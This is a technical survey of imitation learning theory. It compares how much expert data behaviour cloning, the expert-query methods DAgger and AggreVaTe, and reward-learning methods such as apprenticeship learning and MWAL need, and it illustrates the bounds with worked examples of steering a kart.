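# Sample complexity of imitation learning with and without expert queries during training

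## What is learned, who may be asked, and what is counted

Imitation learning is a branch of machine learning in which an algorithm learns to make a sequence of decisions from an expert's behaviour, without seeing a reward, which is a score for how well it is doing. Engineers use it for tasks that people can perform more easily than they can write down a reward for, such as driving a car or flying a helicopter. *Lecture 7* (Cevher, 2025) presents ALVINN, a neural network from 1989 that steered a road vehicle, as one of the first imitation systems built on neural networks. A more recent example is distillation, in which a small language model learns to reproduce the output of a larger one. *When Does On-Policy Interaction Help?* (Viano, Moulin and colleagues, 2026) treats distillation as an instance of the same problem.

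Methods differ in what they take from the expert. Behaviour cloning trains a policy to predict the expert's recorded actions. Reward learning fits a reward to the same recordings and then optimises it. Expert-query methods let the learner act during training and ask the expert what to do in the states it reaches. *A Reduction of Imitation Learning and Structured Prediction to No-Regret Online Learning* (Ross, Gordon and Bagnell, 2011) introduced the best known of these, DAgger (Dataset Aggregation). Theorists disagree about how much expert data each approach needs and when a learned reward can replace expert queries. Some of this disagreement is substantive, and some arises because papers use different definitions.

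### A kart on a track

One task that Ross and his co-authors used was steering a kart in the racing game Super Tux Kart. The kart moves at a fixed speed on a track that floats in space, so it can fall off. Five times a second, the program receives the game image and sets the steering to a value between −1 and 1. A lap involves about 1,000 such decisions.

Formally, this is an episodic Markov decision process. It consists of states (where the kart is and which way it points), actions (steering values), dynamics (the rule that gives the next state from the current state and action), a reward for each step, and a horizon H, the number of steps in an episode, which is about 1,000 here. Suppose the hidden reward is one point for every step that begins with the kart on the track.

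A policy is a rule that picks an action, or a probability for each action, in every state. Its return, J, is the expected total reward over an episode. If the expert never leaves the track, its return is 1,000, and if the learner spends 30 steps of an average lap off the track, its return is 970, so the return gap is 30. The learner never observes either return. The expert doesn't have to be good. *Is Behavior Cloning All You Need?* (Foster, Block and Misra, 2024) allows an arbitrary expert policy, and the aim is to match it, not to find the best possible driving.

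The sample complexity of a method is the amount of data it needs to bring the return gap down to some tolerance ε. This figure depends on the scale of the rewards. Some papers let each step earn up to one point, so a lap is worth up to H, while others rescale the rewards so that the whole lap is worth at most one. If H is 1,000, a gap of 10 points on the first scale is a gap of 0.01 on the second. A requirement of 1/ε² demonstrations on the second scale therefore becomes H²/ε² on the first, and both equal 10,000 demonstrations in this example.

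The proofs rely mostly on two further objects. The state distribution of a policy gives the probability of being in each state at step h when that policy is in control. A learner that drifts towards the edge of the track has a different state distribution from an expert that holds the centre line, and the learner's mistakes cause the difference. The action-value function Q(s, a) of a policy is the expected total reward from the present step to the end of the episode if the kart takes action a in state s and follows the policy from then on.

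### Four kinds of access

| Access | Recorded demonstrations | Environment | Expert during training | Typical method |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Demonstrations only | Yes | None | Absent | Behaviour cloning |
| Demonstrations and known dynamics | Yes | Exact rule for the next state | Absent | Reward learning by planning |
| Demonstrations and rollouts | Yes | Runs of the learner's policy, reward hidden | Absent | Reward learning by trial, including adversarial imitation |
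| Expert queries | Optional | Runs of the learner's policy, reward hidden | Labels states the learner reaches | DAgger |

A demonstration is one complete recorded episode of the expert acting alone, and a rollout is one run of the learner's policy with no expert involved. *Toward the Fundamental Limits of Imitation Learning* (Rajaraman, Yang and colleagues, 2020) compares three of the settings in these rows, which it calls "no-interaction", "known-transition" and "active". The active learner starts with no demonstrations, but it can produce the equivalent of one by following the expert's advice for a whole episode. It can therefore do at least as well as a learner given one demonstration for each of its episodes. Knowing the dynamics is at least as good as having any number of rollouts, since a learner that knows the dynamics can simulate rollouts itself.

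Neither known dynamics nor expert queries give a learner everything the other does. A learner with a perfect simulator of the track can work out where every steering value leads, but it has no record of what the expert would do on the grass verge if the expert never went there. A learner that can query the expert can find that out, one state at a time, without any model of the track. The main question in comparing reward learning with DAgger is whether one kind of knowledge can replace the other.

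Some methods also assume a reset, which lets a rollout start from a chosen state. In *Approximately Optimal Approximate Reinforcement Learning*, Kakade and Langford (2002) called this a considerably weaker assumption than full knowledge of the dynamics, but a much stronger one than "irreversible" experience, in which the learner must follow a single trajectory and cannot go back to an earlier state to try again. Viano et al. survey neighbouring settings, including some where the expert reveals the value of an action as well as its own choice, and some where the learner also sees rewards. Results for those settings do not carry over to the table above.

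Authors use the words "online" and "interactive" for two different settings. Foster and his co-authors use "online" to mean that the learner can query the expert. *Minimax Optimal Online Imitation Learning via Replay Estimation* (2022) uses it to mean that the learner has a fixed set of demonstrations and a simulator for rollouts, but cannot query the expert. Viano and colleagues call expert queries "interactive". *Efficient Imitation under Misspecification* (Espinosa-Dice, Choudhury and colleagues, 2025) uses that word for inverse reinforcement learning, a form of reward learning that uses rollouts without expert queries. So a theorem that "online" learning brings no advantage and another that measures the benefit of "online interaction" may both be true.

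### Demonstrations, labels and rollouts

A bound on the data can be stated in demonstrations, labels or rollouts. A label is the expert's action in one state. Ten recorded laps of the kart provide ten demonstrations, or about 10,000 state-action pairs, and require no rollouts. If the learner drives ten laps and the expert labels every state, this takes ten rollouts and 10,000 labels. If the learner drives 10,000 laps and the expert labels one state in each, this takes the same number of labels but a thousand times as many rollouts.

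In *Interactive and Hybrid Imitation Learning*, Li and Zhang (2024) distinguish an expert who labels whole trajectories from one who labels single states, and note that H single-state requests can replace one whole-trajectory request. They write C for the cost of a label given during training relative to that of one recorded state-action pair. They expect C to be at least one, since judging an unfamiliar situation on request is harder for an expert than just driving.

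A method can use little of one resource and a lot of another, so counting only demonstrations can make it look more efficient than it is. Behaviour cloning needs no rollouts, however many demonstrations it uses. The adversarial method in *Generative Adversarial Imitation Learning* (2016) needed little expert data, but it needed about as much interaction with the environment as a standard reinforcement learning algorithm had needed to train the experts from the true reward.

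The split arises because the two kinds of data resolve different unknowns. *Near-Optimal Second-Order Guarantees for Model-Based Adversarial Imitation Learning* (Li, Zhou and Zhang, 2025) analyses a reward-learning algorithm that also fits a model of the dynamics. Its bound on demonstrations grows with the richness of the class of candidate rewards, and its bound on rollouts with that of the class of candidate dynamics. If the kart's physics were harder to identify, the bound on rollouts would rise but the bound on demonstrations would not change.

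### The performance difference lemma

Nearly every guarantee in this field rests on one identity, which Kakade and Langford proved for any two policies in a setting with discounted future rewards. For an episode of H steps, with E for the expert's policy and π for the learner's, it reads:

J(E) − J(π) = Σₕ average of [ Q^E(s, E(s)) − Q^E(s, π(s)) ], with s drawn from the states that π visits at step h.

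The return gap is a sum over the states the learner visits. Each term is the return lost by taking the learner's action in that state instead of the expert's, assuming the expert chooses every action from the next step on.

A three-step lap shows why this holds. The kart starts on the track. A correct action puts it on the track at the next step and a wrong action puts it off, wherever it was before. The expert always acts correctly and earns 3. The learner errs at the first step and keeps erring in an unfamiliar place, so it earns 1. If the learner drives first and the expert takes over after zero, one, two or three steps, the returns are 3, 2, 1 and 1. The learner's first, second and third steps therefore lower the return by 1, 1 and 0, which are the three terms of the sum. They add up to the whole gap of 2 because the intermediate returns cancel. Ross and his co-authors prove their version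 with the same series of handovers.

The second cost arises off the track, in a state that appears in no demonstration, so a learner with only recordings cannot estimate it directly. An expert who labels the states the learner visits supplies the action missing from the demonstrations.

Swapping the two policies in the lemma gives a mirror form, in which the states come from the expert and the action-values are the learner's. In the three-step lap, the expert is always on the track, where the learner makes only one mistake, at the first step. The mirror form attributes the full 2-point loss to that mistake, because the learner, not the expert, has to drive on from it. Swamy, Choudhury and colleagues (2021) base their classification of methods in *Of Moments and Matching* on this contrast. The mirror form needs only recorded states, which suits an offline learner. But its unknown function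 depends on the dynamics and on whatever policy the learner ends up with, so the class of functions to consider can be far larger than a class of rewards.

The size of a single term in the original form has a name. Recoverability, μ, is the most return that one wrong action can lose if the expert takes over afterwards:

μ = the largest value, over all states, actions and steps, of Q^E(s, E(s)) − Q^E(s, a), or zero if no action loses anything.

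In the three-step lap, μ is 1. On a lap of 1,000 steps, if one bad turn puts the kart off the track for ten steps before the expert can bring it back, μ is 10. If a fall ends the lap, a mistake at the first step loses the remaining 999 points. *Feedback in Imitation Learning* (2021) uses three small processes, with recovery in one step, in k steps and never, to show how far the guarantees of different methods depend on μ. A low μ means that the environment allows quick recovery and the expert is able to achieve it. Because μ is a worst case, a single cliff edge on an otherwise gentle track is enough to make it large. Ross and his co-authors work with costs instead of rewards, which reverses the subtraction, and they take the maximum only over states that the learner can reach.

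For deterministic policies, the lemma and the definition together imply that the return gap is at most μ times the expected number of steps per lap at which the learner's action differs from the expert's, counted on laps the learner drives. If μ = 10 and the actions differ at five steps per lap on average, the gap is at most 50 points.

### Classes of policies, rewards and values

A learner searches a class of policies chosen in advance, and most theorems assume that this class contains the expert's policy, an assumption called realizability. Suppose the class holds ten rules of the form "begin to turn d metres before the bend", with d equal to 10, 20 and so on up to 100. An expert who turns at 40 metres is in the class, but one who turns at 45 metres is not, and the class is then misspecified. Espinosa-Dice et al. give less artificial examples. In one, a human driver at a junction responds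 to hand gestures that the car's sensors cannot recognise, and more demonstrations cannot remove the resulting error.

Realizability can also apply to rewards or to action-values. A reward class made of weighted sums of "on the track" and "distance from the centre line" contains the kart's true reward, with weights of one and zero. It would not contain the true reward if that reward also penalised jerky steering. A value class is realizable if it contains the expert's action-value function, which depends on the dynamics and the expert's later choices as well as the reward. The three assumptions can differ greatly in what they require. Two weights describe this reward class, whereas the linear controller in the Super Tux Kart experiment took in 1,425 numbers, three colour values for each pixel of a 25-by-19 image. Theorems may also combine assumptions. Li and colleagues, for example, require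 the true reward, the true dynamics and the optimal policy to lie in their respective classes.

Theorists usually measure the richness of a finite policy class Π, and so the amount of data needed to choose from it, by log|Π|, the logarithm of the number of policies it contains. They use the logarithm because the probability that a wrong policy matches the expert on every example falls exponentially with the number of examples. If a policy disagrees with a deterministic expert with probability at least p on each independent example, it matches the expert on all n examples with probability at most e^(−pn). The chance that any such policy in Π does so is therefore at most |Π|e^(−pn), which is small once n exceeds log|Π|/p by a modest margin. For the ten turning rules, log|Π| is 2.3, and 53 examples are enough to rule out, with 95 per cent confidence, every rule that is wrong at least a tenth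 of the time. A table that assigns one of three steering actions to each of 1,000 states allows 3 to the power 1,000 policies, so log|Π| is about 1,099 and the same guarantee requires about 11,000 examples. For infinite classes, theorists replace the number of policies with a covering number, the number of functions needed to come within a small tolerance of every function in the class.

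## The case for asking the expert during training

Enough examples guarantee a low error rate, but only on states from the same distribution as the examples. In behaviour cloning, the examples come from the expert's driving. Once the learner drives, the state distribution changes and the guarantee no longer applies. Statisticians call this covariate shift. In *Efficient Reductions for Imitation Learning*, Ross and Bagnell (2010) argued that it makes errors compound, and that the remedy is to keep the expert available while the learner practises. Bagnell still teaches DAgger as an answer to covariate shift, according to notes on one of his lectures, *DAgger & Covariate Shift in IL* (Duisterhof, Truong and Agrawal, 2025).

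### How a small error rate becomes a large loss

Suppose each step earns between zero and one point, and a cloned policy disagrees with a deterministic expert in a fraction ε of the states on the expert's laps. Until its first disagreement, the learner takes exactly the expert's actions, so it is in a state the expert would also have reached. The probability that the first disagreement comes at step h is therefore at most εₕ, the error rate on the expert's states at that step. From then on the learner can lose at most one point per step, or H − h + 1 points in all. Adding up the steps gives

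J(E) − J(π) ≤ Σₕ εₕ (H − h + 1) ≤ H Σₕ εₕ = H²ε.

The bound H²ε has two factors of H because the first mistake can happen at any of H steps and can affect up to H steps. If H = 100 and ε = 0.001, the bound is 10 points per lap. If each error affected only the step at which it happened, the loss would be Hε, or 0.1 points.

Some tasks reach the bound. Suppose the lap begins with a fork. The expert turns left and earns a point at each of the 100 steps, but turning right earns nothing for the whole lap. A learner that turns right on one lap in ten, and otherwise copies the expert, makes an average of 0.1 errors over the 100 states of an expert lap, so ε is 0.001. Its return gap is 0.1 × 100 = 10 points, which is exactly H²ε. The example in the 2010 paper uses the same arithmetic. As Ross and colleagues quote it, the learner's cost is (1 − εH) times the expert's cost, plus H²ε.

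The fork puts all the risk at the worst moment. If the learner instead errs with probability 0.001 at every step, and one error forfeits that point and all later ones, it loses 4.9 points on average, which is about half the bound but still 49 times Hε. Ross and his co-authors also cite a 2006 example by Kääriäinen, in which a program predicts each item of a sequence from the one before. Its error rate is ε when the previous item is correct, but in use it must rely on its own last prediction. For 100 items and ε = 0.001, Kääriäinen's formula gives 4.7 expected mistakes, compared with 0.1 if the program always had the correct previous item.

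### DAgger step by step

The two remedies in the 2010 paper hand control from the expert to the learner gradually. Forward training fits a separate policy for each step of the episode, in order, on the states that the earlier policies reach. It has to fit all H policies before it has a usable result, which is impractical for long episodes. The other method, SMILe, builds a random mixture of policies, and some policies in the mixture drive worse than others. DAgger produces a single deterministic policy instead, by repeating four steps:

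1. The current policy drives one or more laps. In the first round the expert usually drives instead, which yields ordinary demonstrations.
2. The expert labels each visited state with the action it would have taken there. In the simplest version these labels do not steer the kart, so the learner's mistakes run their course.
3. The program adds the labelled states to those from all earlier rounds.
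4. A supervised learning algorithm fits a new policy to the whole collection, and that policy drives in the next round.

If the kart drifts onto the verge in round three, the policy for round four trains on verge states, each labelled with the steering an expert would use to get back. In an optional variant, the expert takes over at random for a fraction of the steps, which stops a poor early policy from filling the dataset with states that a better one would never visit. This fraction must shrink towards zero over the rounds. After N rounds, the engineer keeps the policy that performs best in a validation test.

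The expert can be a program instead of a person. *Deep AutoRally*, a project on fast autonomous driving, used DAgger and allowed the expert to be an optimal controller that relies on heavy computation and sensors, such as GPS, that the learned policy lacks at test time. Such a program can label thousands of states without the fatigue that a human expert would feel.

### From online learning to a bound of μHε

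Each new policy changes the states in the next round, so it isn't obvious that repeated refitting settles down. Ross and his co-authors answered this with the theory of online learning. An online learning algorithm makes a choice in each round and only afterwards finds out its loss. The loss function can change arbitrarily from round to round. The algorithm's average regret is its average loss minus that of the best single choice in hindsight. A no-regret algorithm is one whose average regret goes to zero as the number of rounds grows.

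In DAgger the choice in round i is the policy πᵢ. The loss function for the round, ℓᵢ(π), is the rate at which a policy π disagrees with the expert on the states that πᵢ visits. The algorithm's own loss, ℓᵢ(πᵢ), is then the error rate of πᵢ on its own states, which cloning leaves uncontrolled. If the average regret after N rounds is γ_N, then

(1/N) Σᵢ ℓᵢ(πᵢ) ≤ ε_N + γ_N,

where ε_N is the error rate, over the states from all N rounds, of the policy in the class that fits them best. The smallest of N numbers is never above their average. So at least one policy in the sequence has an error rate of at most ε_N + γ_N on the states it visits itself.

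Refitting to all past data is a standard online strategy called follow-the-leader. It is a no-regret strategy if the loss is strongly convex, which means the loss curves upwards at least as steeply as some fixed parabola. A plain count of disagreements is not convex, so the theorem uses a strongly convex loss that is never smaller than the count. This is a stronger requirement than having a good classifier.

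A policy with error rate ε on its own states disagrees with the expert Hε times per lap on average. By the performance difference lemma, each disagreement loses at most μ points, so the return gap is at most μHε. For DAgger's best policy, ε is at most ε_N + γ_N. Ross and his co-authors show that with unlimited rollouts per round, μH rounds, up to logarithmic factors, are enough to reduce the regret term μHγ_N to a constant. With only a few rollouts per round, they show that on the order of μ²H² rounds are enough.

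For H = 100, ε = 0.001 and μ = 2, the bound is 0.2 points, compared with 10 for cloning. This comparison somewhat overstates DAgger's advantage, because ε is measured on the expert's states in the cloning bound and on the learner's states in DAgger's. A policy that has to fit both the racing line and every recovery from the verge may not reach an error of 0.001. The theorem doesn't guarantee that ε_N is small, only that the learner will do about as well as its policy class allows on the states it actually meets.

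For example, μ is 2 if a wrong turn loses one point immediately and the loss halves at each later step with the expert back in control, since 1 + ½ + ¼ + … = 2. The advantage disappears if a mistake is irreversible. On the lap where one error forfeits all remaining points, μ is 100, and the bound is 100 × 100 × 0.001 = 10 points, the same as for cloning. The actual average loss is also the same for both methods, 4.9 points, if the learner errs with probability 0.001 at each step while it still has points to earn. Expert labels for the states after the mistake don't help, because no action there earns points.

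### Evidence from two video games

In the Super Tux Kart experiment, the game puts a fallen kart back in the centre of the track, so recovery is always possible. Ross and his co-authors gave DAgger one labelled lap per round. After five rounds the kart almost never fell, and after fifteen it did not fall at all. With SMILe, the kart still fell about twice a lap after twenty rounds. More expert laps did not improve cloning, because most were alike and showed little about how to recover.

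In *Super Mario Bros.*, the expert was a planning program with access to the game's internal state. It always jumped over obstacles from a distance, so a cloned Mario that ended up right against an obstacle often got stuck. DAgger added such states to its training data and learned to get unstuck. It travelled about 3,000 units per stage on average, out of a possible 4,200 to 4,300. The gain was modest on a handwriting task, where the previous predicted letter is only a small part of the next input. DAgger identified 85.5 per cent of characters correctly, compared with 83.6 per cent for supervised training.

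Both game experiments used linear policies on image features, which probably could not reproduce the expert exactly. In the Mario game, the learner also lacked information that the planner had. The results show that expert labels help in practice, but they do not separate the effect of unfamiliar states from the effect of too small a policy class.

### AggreVaTe: learning what each mistake costs

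DAgger treats every disagreement with the expert as equally bad. Ross and Bagnell (2014), in *Reinforcement and Imitation Learning via Interactive No-Regret Learning*, describe how this can go wrong on a road beside a cliff. If a car drives over the edge immediately, and the expert would just hold the wheel straight from then on, the expert becomes very easy to imitate. A policy that drives off the cliff could therefore have a low error rate on the states it visits.

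The AggreVaTe algorithm (Aggregate Values to Imitate) trains the learner on estimated action values instead of the expert's actions. For each data point, the program picks a random step and lets the learner drive until that step, then tries one action and hands control to the expert for the rest of the lap. The reward from that step onwards is an estimate of Q^E(s, a), the expert's action-value. The program pools these estimates over all rounds and fits a policy that chooses actions with high estimated value.

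Suppose two policies each disagree with the expert once per 100-step lap. The first errs on a gentle bend and loses 1 point, and the second errs at the cliff edge and loses 50. DAgger's loss is 0.01 for both. The average loss in action-value is 0.01 per step for the first and 0.5 for the second, and multiplying by H = 100 gives their true return gaps, 1 and 50. By the same calculation, AggreVaTe guarantees that after many rounds the return gap is at most H times the average value that the best policy in the class loses on the collected states. This bound has no factor of μ because AggreVaTe estimates the terms of the performance difference lemma directly, whereas DAgger replaces each with its worst case.

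AggreVaTe needs more from the expert and the environment than DAgger does. Someone has to supply action-values, or the program has to observe rewards while the expert finishes the lap, so AggreVaTe doesn't fit the setting where rewards stay hidden. Each lap also yields only one estimate, while DAgger gets a label at every step. Ross and Bagnell suggest using DAgger to reach a reasonable policy first and AggreVaTe to refine it. In the version of AggreVaTe that tries actions uniformly at random and fits their values by regression, the bound also grows with the square root of the regression error, so making the bound ten times smaller requires making the error a hundred times smaller.

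Action-values can also mislead a learner that is much less skilled than its expert. Ross and Bagnell imagine a choice between a short road with a cliff on each side and a longer, safe road. The expert can drive the short road, so that road has better action-values. If no policy in the learner's class can stay on it, AggreVaTe may choose it anyway and eventually fall, even though the class contains a policy that would arrive by the safe road.

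### How much expert data a small problem needs

The bounds H²ε and μHε depend on the error rate ε but don't show how much data the learner needs to reach it. That question has a precise answer in tabular problems, where the learner can list all |S| states and the expert's action in one state gives no information about its action in any other. We assume that the expert is deterministic but may act differently in the same state at different steps, and that each step earns at most one point.

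A cloned policy then makes mistakes only in states that are missing from the demonstrations. A state that occurs with probability p at some step is absent from all N demonstrations with probability (1 − p)^N, so it contributes at most p(1 − p)^N to the expected error rate. This is at most 0.37/N for any p. Summing over the states gives an error rate of order |S|/N and, by the quadratic bound, a return gap of order |S|H²/N. Rajaraman and colleagues proved this rate in 2020. Their proof for experts who choose actions at random is different and adds a factor of log N.

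Rajaraman, Han and colleagues (2021), in *On the Value of Interaction and Function Approximation in Imitation Learning*, obtained a gap of order μ|S|H/N from N rollouts in which the expert labels every step. A learner that simply memorises the labels achieves this rate. It can be wrong in a given state at a given step only once, because the expert corrects it there. It therefore makes at most |S|H mistakes over all N rollouts, and each mistake loses at most μ points. The average gap of the N policies it uses is at most μ|S|H/N, and picking one of them at random achieves that average. The published algorithm instead adjusts a probability for each action, and its proof has an extra factor of log|A|, where |A| is the number of actions.

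The last column of this table gives the number of episodes for a gap of one point when |S| = 50, H = 100 and μ = 2, ignoring constants and logarithms. In each row, the expert supplies H actions per episode.

| Learner | Achievable gap | Lower bound for every learner of this kind | Episodes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Demonstrations only | \|S\|H²/N | \|S\|H²/N, even if recovery is easy | 500,000 |
| Expert queries, no limit on μ | \|S\|H²/N | \|S\|H²/N | 500,000 |
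| Expert queries, recoverability μ | μ\|S\|H/N | μ\|S\|H/N | 10,000 |

A lower bound for every learner means that every algorithm has a return gap of at least this order on some task. The example in the 2010 paper is much weaker. It gives one policy with a small error rate and a large return gap, but cloning would not produce that policy. On the fork, a single demonstration shows the left turn, and a cloned policy then copies it every time. Rajaraman and his co-authors observed in 2020 that cloning also has no return gap after one demonstration in the original example. So the example proves that a low error rate alone cannot guarantee a better bound than H²ε, but it does not prove that cloning needs a lot of data. Foster and his co-authors later use this distinction against the quadratic argument.

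For the lower bound without recovery, the 2020 paper uses a task with many rare states, each with a probability of about 1/N at every step. The expert's action gives a reward of 1 and leads to a new random state. Any other action leads to a state with no reward and no exit. The learner eventually reaches a rare state that is not in its data and has to guess. Queries do not help, because the learner reaches new states only by following the expert, and an episode in which it always does so is equivalent to another demonstration. So in the worst case, DAgger cannot improve on cloning. The lower bound for queries with recoverability μ comes from the same task with every reward multiplied by μ/H, and it applies once N is at least |S|H.

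The first row of the table is the strongest evidence for asking the expert. Rajaraman and colleagues added a single recovery action that leads out of the dead state. An expert who lands there leaves at the next step, so one mistake loses only two points. No demonstration shows the state, so an offline learner has to guess which action that is. If there are at least as many actions as steps, it has a constant probability of guessing wrong for the rest of the episode, and its gap remains of order |S|H²/N. A learner that can query the expert finds out the recovery action on its first visit.

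The proof depends on that large number of actions. With only three steering actions, a learner that acted at random in the dead state would find the exit after three attempts on average. Even with many actions, a learner that knew the dynamics would not need to ask the expert for the exit, because it could look up which action leads back to familiar states.

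## The case for matching the expert through a learned reward

A learner that knows which actions lead back to familiar states can plan its own recovery. In reward learning, which generalises this idea, the learner looks for behaviour that would earn as much reward as the expert's, without querying the expert. Demonstrations don't contain enough information to identify the reward the expert was pursuing, so the learner can't do this by recovering that reward and optimising it.

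### Many rewards explain the same behaviour

Ng and Russell described the difficulty in *Algorithms for inverse reinforcement learning* (2000). Inverse reinforcement learning means finding the reward that an observed, optimal policy is optimising. They characterised all the rewards for which a given policy is optimal. If the reward depends only on the state, the expert's policy is optimal when its action always leads, on average, to states at least as valuable as those any other action leads to. A state's value is the expected future reward from following the expert's policy from there. A constant reward meets this condition for every policy, because it makes all states equally valuable.

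If the kart's expert always holds the centre line, its driving is optimal for a reward of one point per step on the track, for two points per step, for a reward that grows with closeness to the centre line, and for a reward of zero everywhere. More laps can't show which reward is correct, since even complete knowledge of the expert's policy is consistent with all four. A learner that picked the zero reward could end up with any policy, including driving straight off the track, because every policy is optimal under that reward.

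### Matching on every candidate reward

Abbeel and Ng (2004), in *Apprenticeship Learning via Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, showed that the learner doesn't have to choose. They assumed that the true reward is a weighted sum of d known features of the state, such as "on the track" or "near the centre line", with unknown weights w₁ to w_d whose absolute values add up to at most one. Let Fᵢ(π) be the expected total of feature i over a lap that policy π drives. The return is then the same weighted sum of these totals, so

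|J(E) − J(π)| = |Σᵢ wᵢ (Fᵢ(E) − Fᵢ(π))| ≤ the largest of |Fᵢ(E) − Fᵢ(π)| over the d features.

The right-hand side doesn't contain the weights. Suppose the expert spends 1,000 steps of a lap on the track and 300 near the centre line, and the learner spends 990 and 320. The return gap is at most 20 points for any permitted weights, and it is 10 if only steps on the track count. The constant reward does no harm here, since every policy matches the expert on it and it therefore adds no constraint.

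The same argument works for any class of rewards. If the true reward is in the class and a policy earns within ε of the expert's return on every reward in the class, the return gap is at most ε. *Model-Free Imitation Learning with Policy Optimization* (2016) formulates Abbeel and Ng's method and its main successors as minimising the learner's largest shortfall over a class of rewards.

### The reward game

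A search for such a policy can take the form of a game between two players. One picks the reward that best separates the expert from the learner, and the other improves the learner's policy on that reward. In Abbeel and Ng's version:

1. The learner starts with an arbitrary policy, and the program computes its feature totals.
2. The reward player finds the weights for which the expert beats every policy found so far by the widest margin.
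3. If that margin is at most ε, the game ends.
4. Otherwise, the policy player computes an optimal policy for those weights, the program adds it to the list, and the game returns to step 2.

Suppose a road has two lanes, and the features are "in the left lane" and "in the right lane". The expert spends 60 of 100 steps in the left lane and 40 in the right. The learner's first policy always stays in the right lane. The reward player chooses a weight of ½ for the left lane and −½ for the right, which gives the expert 10 points and the learner −50. The policy player responds with a second policy that always stays in the left lane. Any reward that favours one lane now scores the policy that stays in that lane above the expert, so no weights score the expert above both policies, and the game ends.

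The learner then mixes its two policies by choosing one at random at the start of each lap, picking the left-lane policy with probability 0.6. Its average totals are 60 and 40, and its return equals the expert's for every pair of weights. But it has not recovered a reward, and unlike the expert, it never changes lanes within a lap.

This freedom is useful only if the class contains the true reward. If the expert was changing lanes to avoid other cars, the mixed policy would hit them, because neither feature records a collision. *Generative Adversarial Imitation Learning* criticizes linear reward classes in general because the learner may match every feature and still not behave like the expert, unless the features are very carefully designed. The damage is limited if the class nearly contains the true reward. In Syed and Schapire's analysis in *A Game-Theoretic Approach to Apprenticeship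 Learning*, an error of at most 0.05 per step in the best available reward adds at most 10 points to the gap over 100 steps.

Abbeel and Ng tested their method in a simulator of highway driving, with features for the car's lane and its distance from the nearest car in that lane. One of them drove for two minutes in each of five styles, including "nice", which meant avoiding collisions, and "nasty", which meant trying to hit as many cars as possible. In the nice style, the driver spent 59.8 per cent of the time in the right lane, and the learned policy spent 60.4 per cent. In the nasty style, the driver was in collision 11.7 per cent of the time and the learned policy 13.3 per cent, though the two differed more in their use of lanes. Nobody had specified a true reward, so the experiment could not measure a return gap.

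A second experiment did have a true reward. It used a grid of 128 by 128 cells divided into 64 square regions, only a few of which had a reward. With one feature per region, the method came close to the expert's return after a few demonstrations, far fewer than were needed by a learner that copied the expert's action in each cell it had seen. The method had to estimate 64 totals, one per region, while the copying learner had to fill in a table of 16,384 cells. The method also knew the dynamics and could solve each planning problem exactly, whereas the copying learner had no way to use the dynamics.

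### Learning to beat a poor expert

Abbeel and Ng's learner matches a bad expert as closely as a good one. Syed and Schapire changed this by requiring all the reward weights to be non-negative, so the engineer has to say in advance that more of each feature is better. The learner then maximises its advantage over the expert under the worst permitted weights.

Their algorithm, MWAL (Multiplicative Weights for Apprenticeship Learning), applies the same kind of no-regret online learning as the analysis of DAgger, but to the rewards. It starts with equal weights on all features. In each round, the policy player computes an optimal policy for the current weights. The algorithm then lowers the feature weights, with larger reductions for features on which this policy did better relative to the expert. This shifts the reward towards the features on which the learner does worst relative to the expert.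 The output is a random mixture of the policies from all rounds.

The worst-case advantage of the best mixture, v, cannot be negative. For any fixed weights, an optimal policy earns at least as much as the expert. By von Neumann's minimax theorem, the value of the game is the same whichever player commits first, so a single mixture does at least as well as the expert for all weights at once. MWAL guarantees a return of at least J(E) + v − ε.

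In Syed and Schapire's driving simulator, one expert drove slowly and tried to hit cars and leave the road. The expert had 2.23 collisions per second, and Abbeel and Ng's method had the same rate. MWAL drove at medium speed with no collisions. The improvement came from the signs of the features, since MWAL drove just as well without an expert. If engineers don't know a feature's sign, they can include both the feature and its negative, but doing this for every feature forces v to zero, so the learner can only match the expert.

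### How many demonstrations the game needs

The program has to estimate the expert's feature totals from recordings, and this determines how many demonstrations it needs. If each feature lies between −1 and 1, its total over a lap lies between −H and H. By Hoeffding's inequality, the average over m laps misses the true total by more than τ with probability at most 2e^(−mτ²/(2H²)). The chance that this happens for any of the d features is at most d times as large. Syed and Schapire set τ to ε/3, which leaves room for the errors of an unfinished game. With confidence 1 − δ, a return gap of at most ε then requires

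m ≥ (18H²/ε²) ln(2d/δ)

demonstrations, if the program knows the dynamics and plans without error. Their theorem discounts future rewards, and H here stands for its effective horizon.

For H = 100, ten features, 95 per cent confidence and a tolerance of 10 points, the formula gives about 10,800 demonstrations. With 1,000 features it gives about 19,100, less than twice as many for a hundred times the features. The formula doesn't depend on the number of states. Abbeel and Ng's original bound has an extra factor of d and gives about 12,000 and 2.1 million for the same two cases. Syed and Schapire thought their analysis of the data would also apply to the older algorithm, so the improvement probably comes from the proof rather than the algorithm.

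The tolerance affects the first figure much more than the number of features does. Reducing the tolerance from 10 points to 1 raises that figure from 10,800 to about 1.08 million. At a tolerance of 10 points with ten features, the theorem also requires about 9,300 rounds of the game, and the learner has to solve a complete planning problem in each. For unknown dynamics, Syed and Schapire only sketch an extension that estimates them from the demonstrations.

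### Three things a learner can match

Swamy and colleagues generalised the game to cover cloning and DAgger as well. In each of their three templates, one player chooses a function that separates the learner from the expert, and the other changes the policy to remove the difference. The templates differ in what this function represents and where the comparison is made. The table below omits constant factors and uses ε for the largest average difference per step that remains at the end of the game, with action-values rescaled to the size of a single reward.

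| What the learner matches | Access beyond demonstrations | Gap at most | Gap can reach | Examples |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rewards, on its own laps and the expert's | Rollouts | εH | εH | Abbeel and Ng's method, adversarial imitation |
| Action-values, on the expert's states | None | εH² | εH² | Behaviour cloning |
| Action-values, on the learner's states | Rollouts and expert queries | εμH | εH | DAgger, AggreVaTe |

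The second and third rows come from the two forms of the performance difference lemma, but the first row doesn't need it. A return is a sum of H rewards, so if the learner's average reward per step is within ε of the expert's for every reward in the class, the two returns differ by at most εH. This bound doesn't depend on recoverability, because the rollouts already include everything that happens after a mistake.

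The fork from the previous section illustrates the difference between the εH and εH² bounds. The learner that turns right on one lap in ten has a gap of 10 points, and its ε on the expert's states is 0.001. On rollouts it averages 0.9 points per step instead of 1, so ε is 0.1. Both bounds give exactly 10 points, since 0.001 × 100² = 0.1 × 100. For the same policy, the error that reward matching measures during training is a hundred times larger, so a learner that continues until this error is 0.001 ends up with a gap of 0.1 points instead of 10.

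Reaching that value of ε can be very hard if mistakes are irreversible. On the lap where one error forfeits all remaining points, a learner that errs with probability 0.001 per step loses 4.9 points, which is a matching error of 0.049. For a matching error of 0.001, it could err with a probability of only about 0.00002 per step. Swamy and colleagues therefore say that neither reward matching nor expert queries are a "silver bullet" when the expert cannot recover from a mistake.

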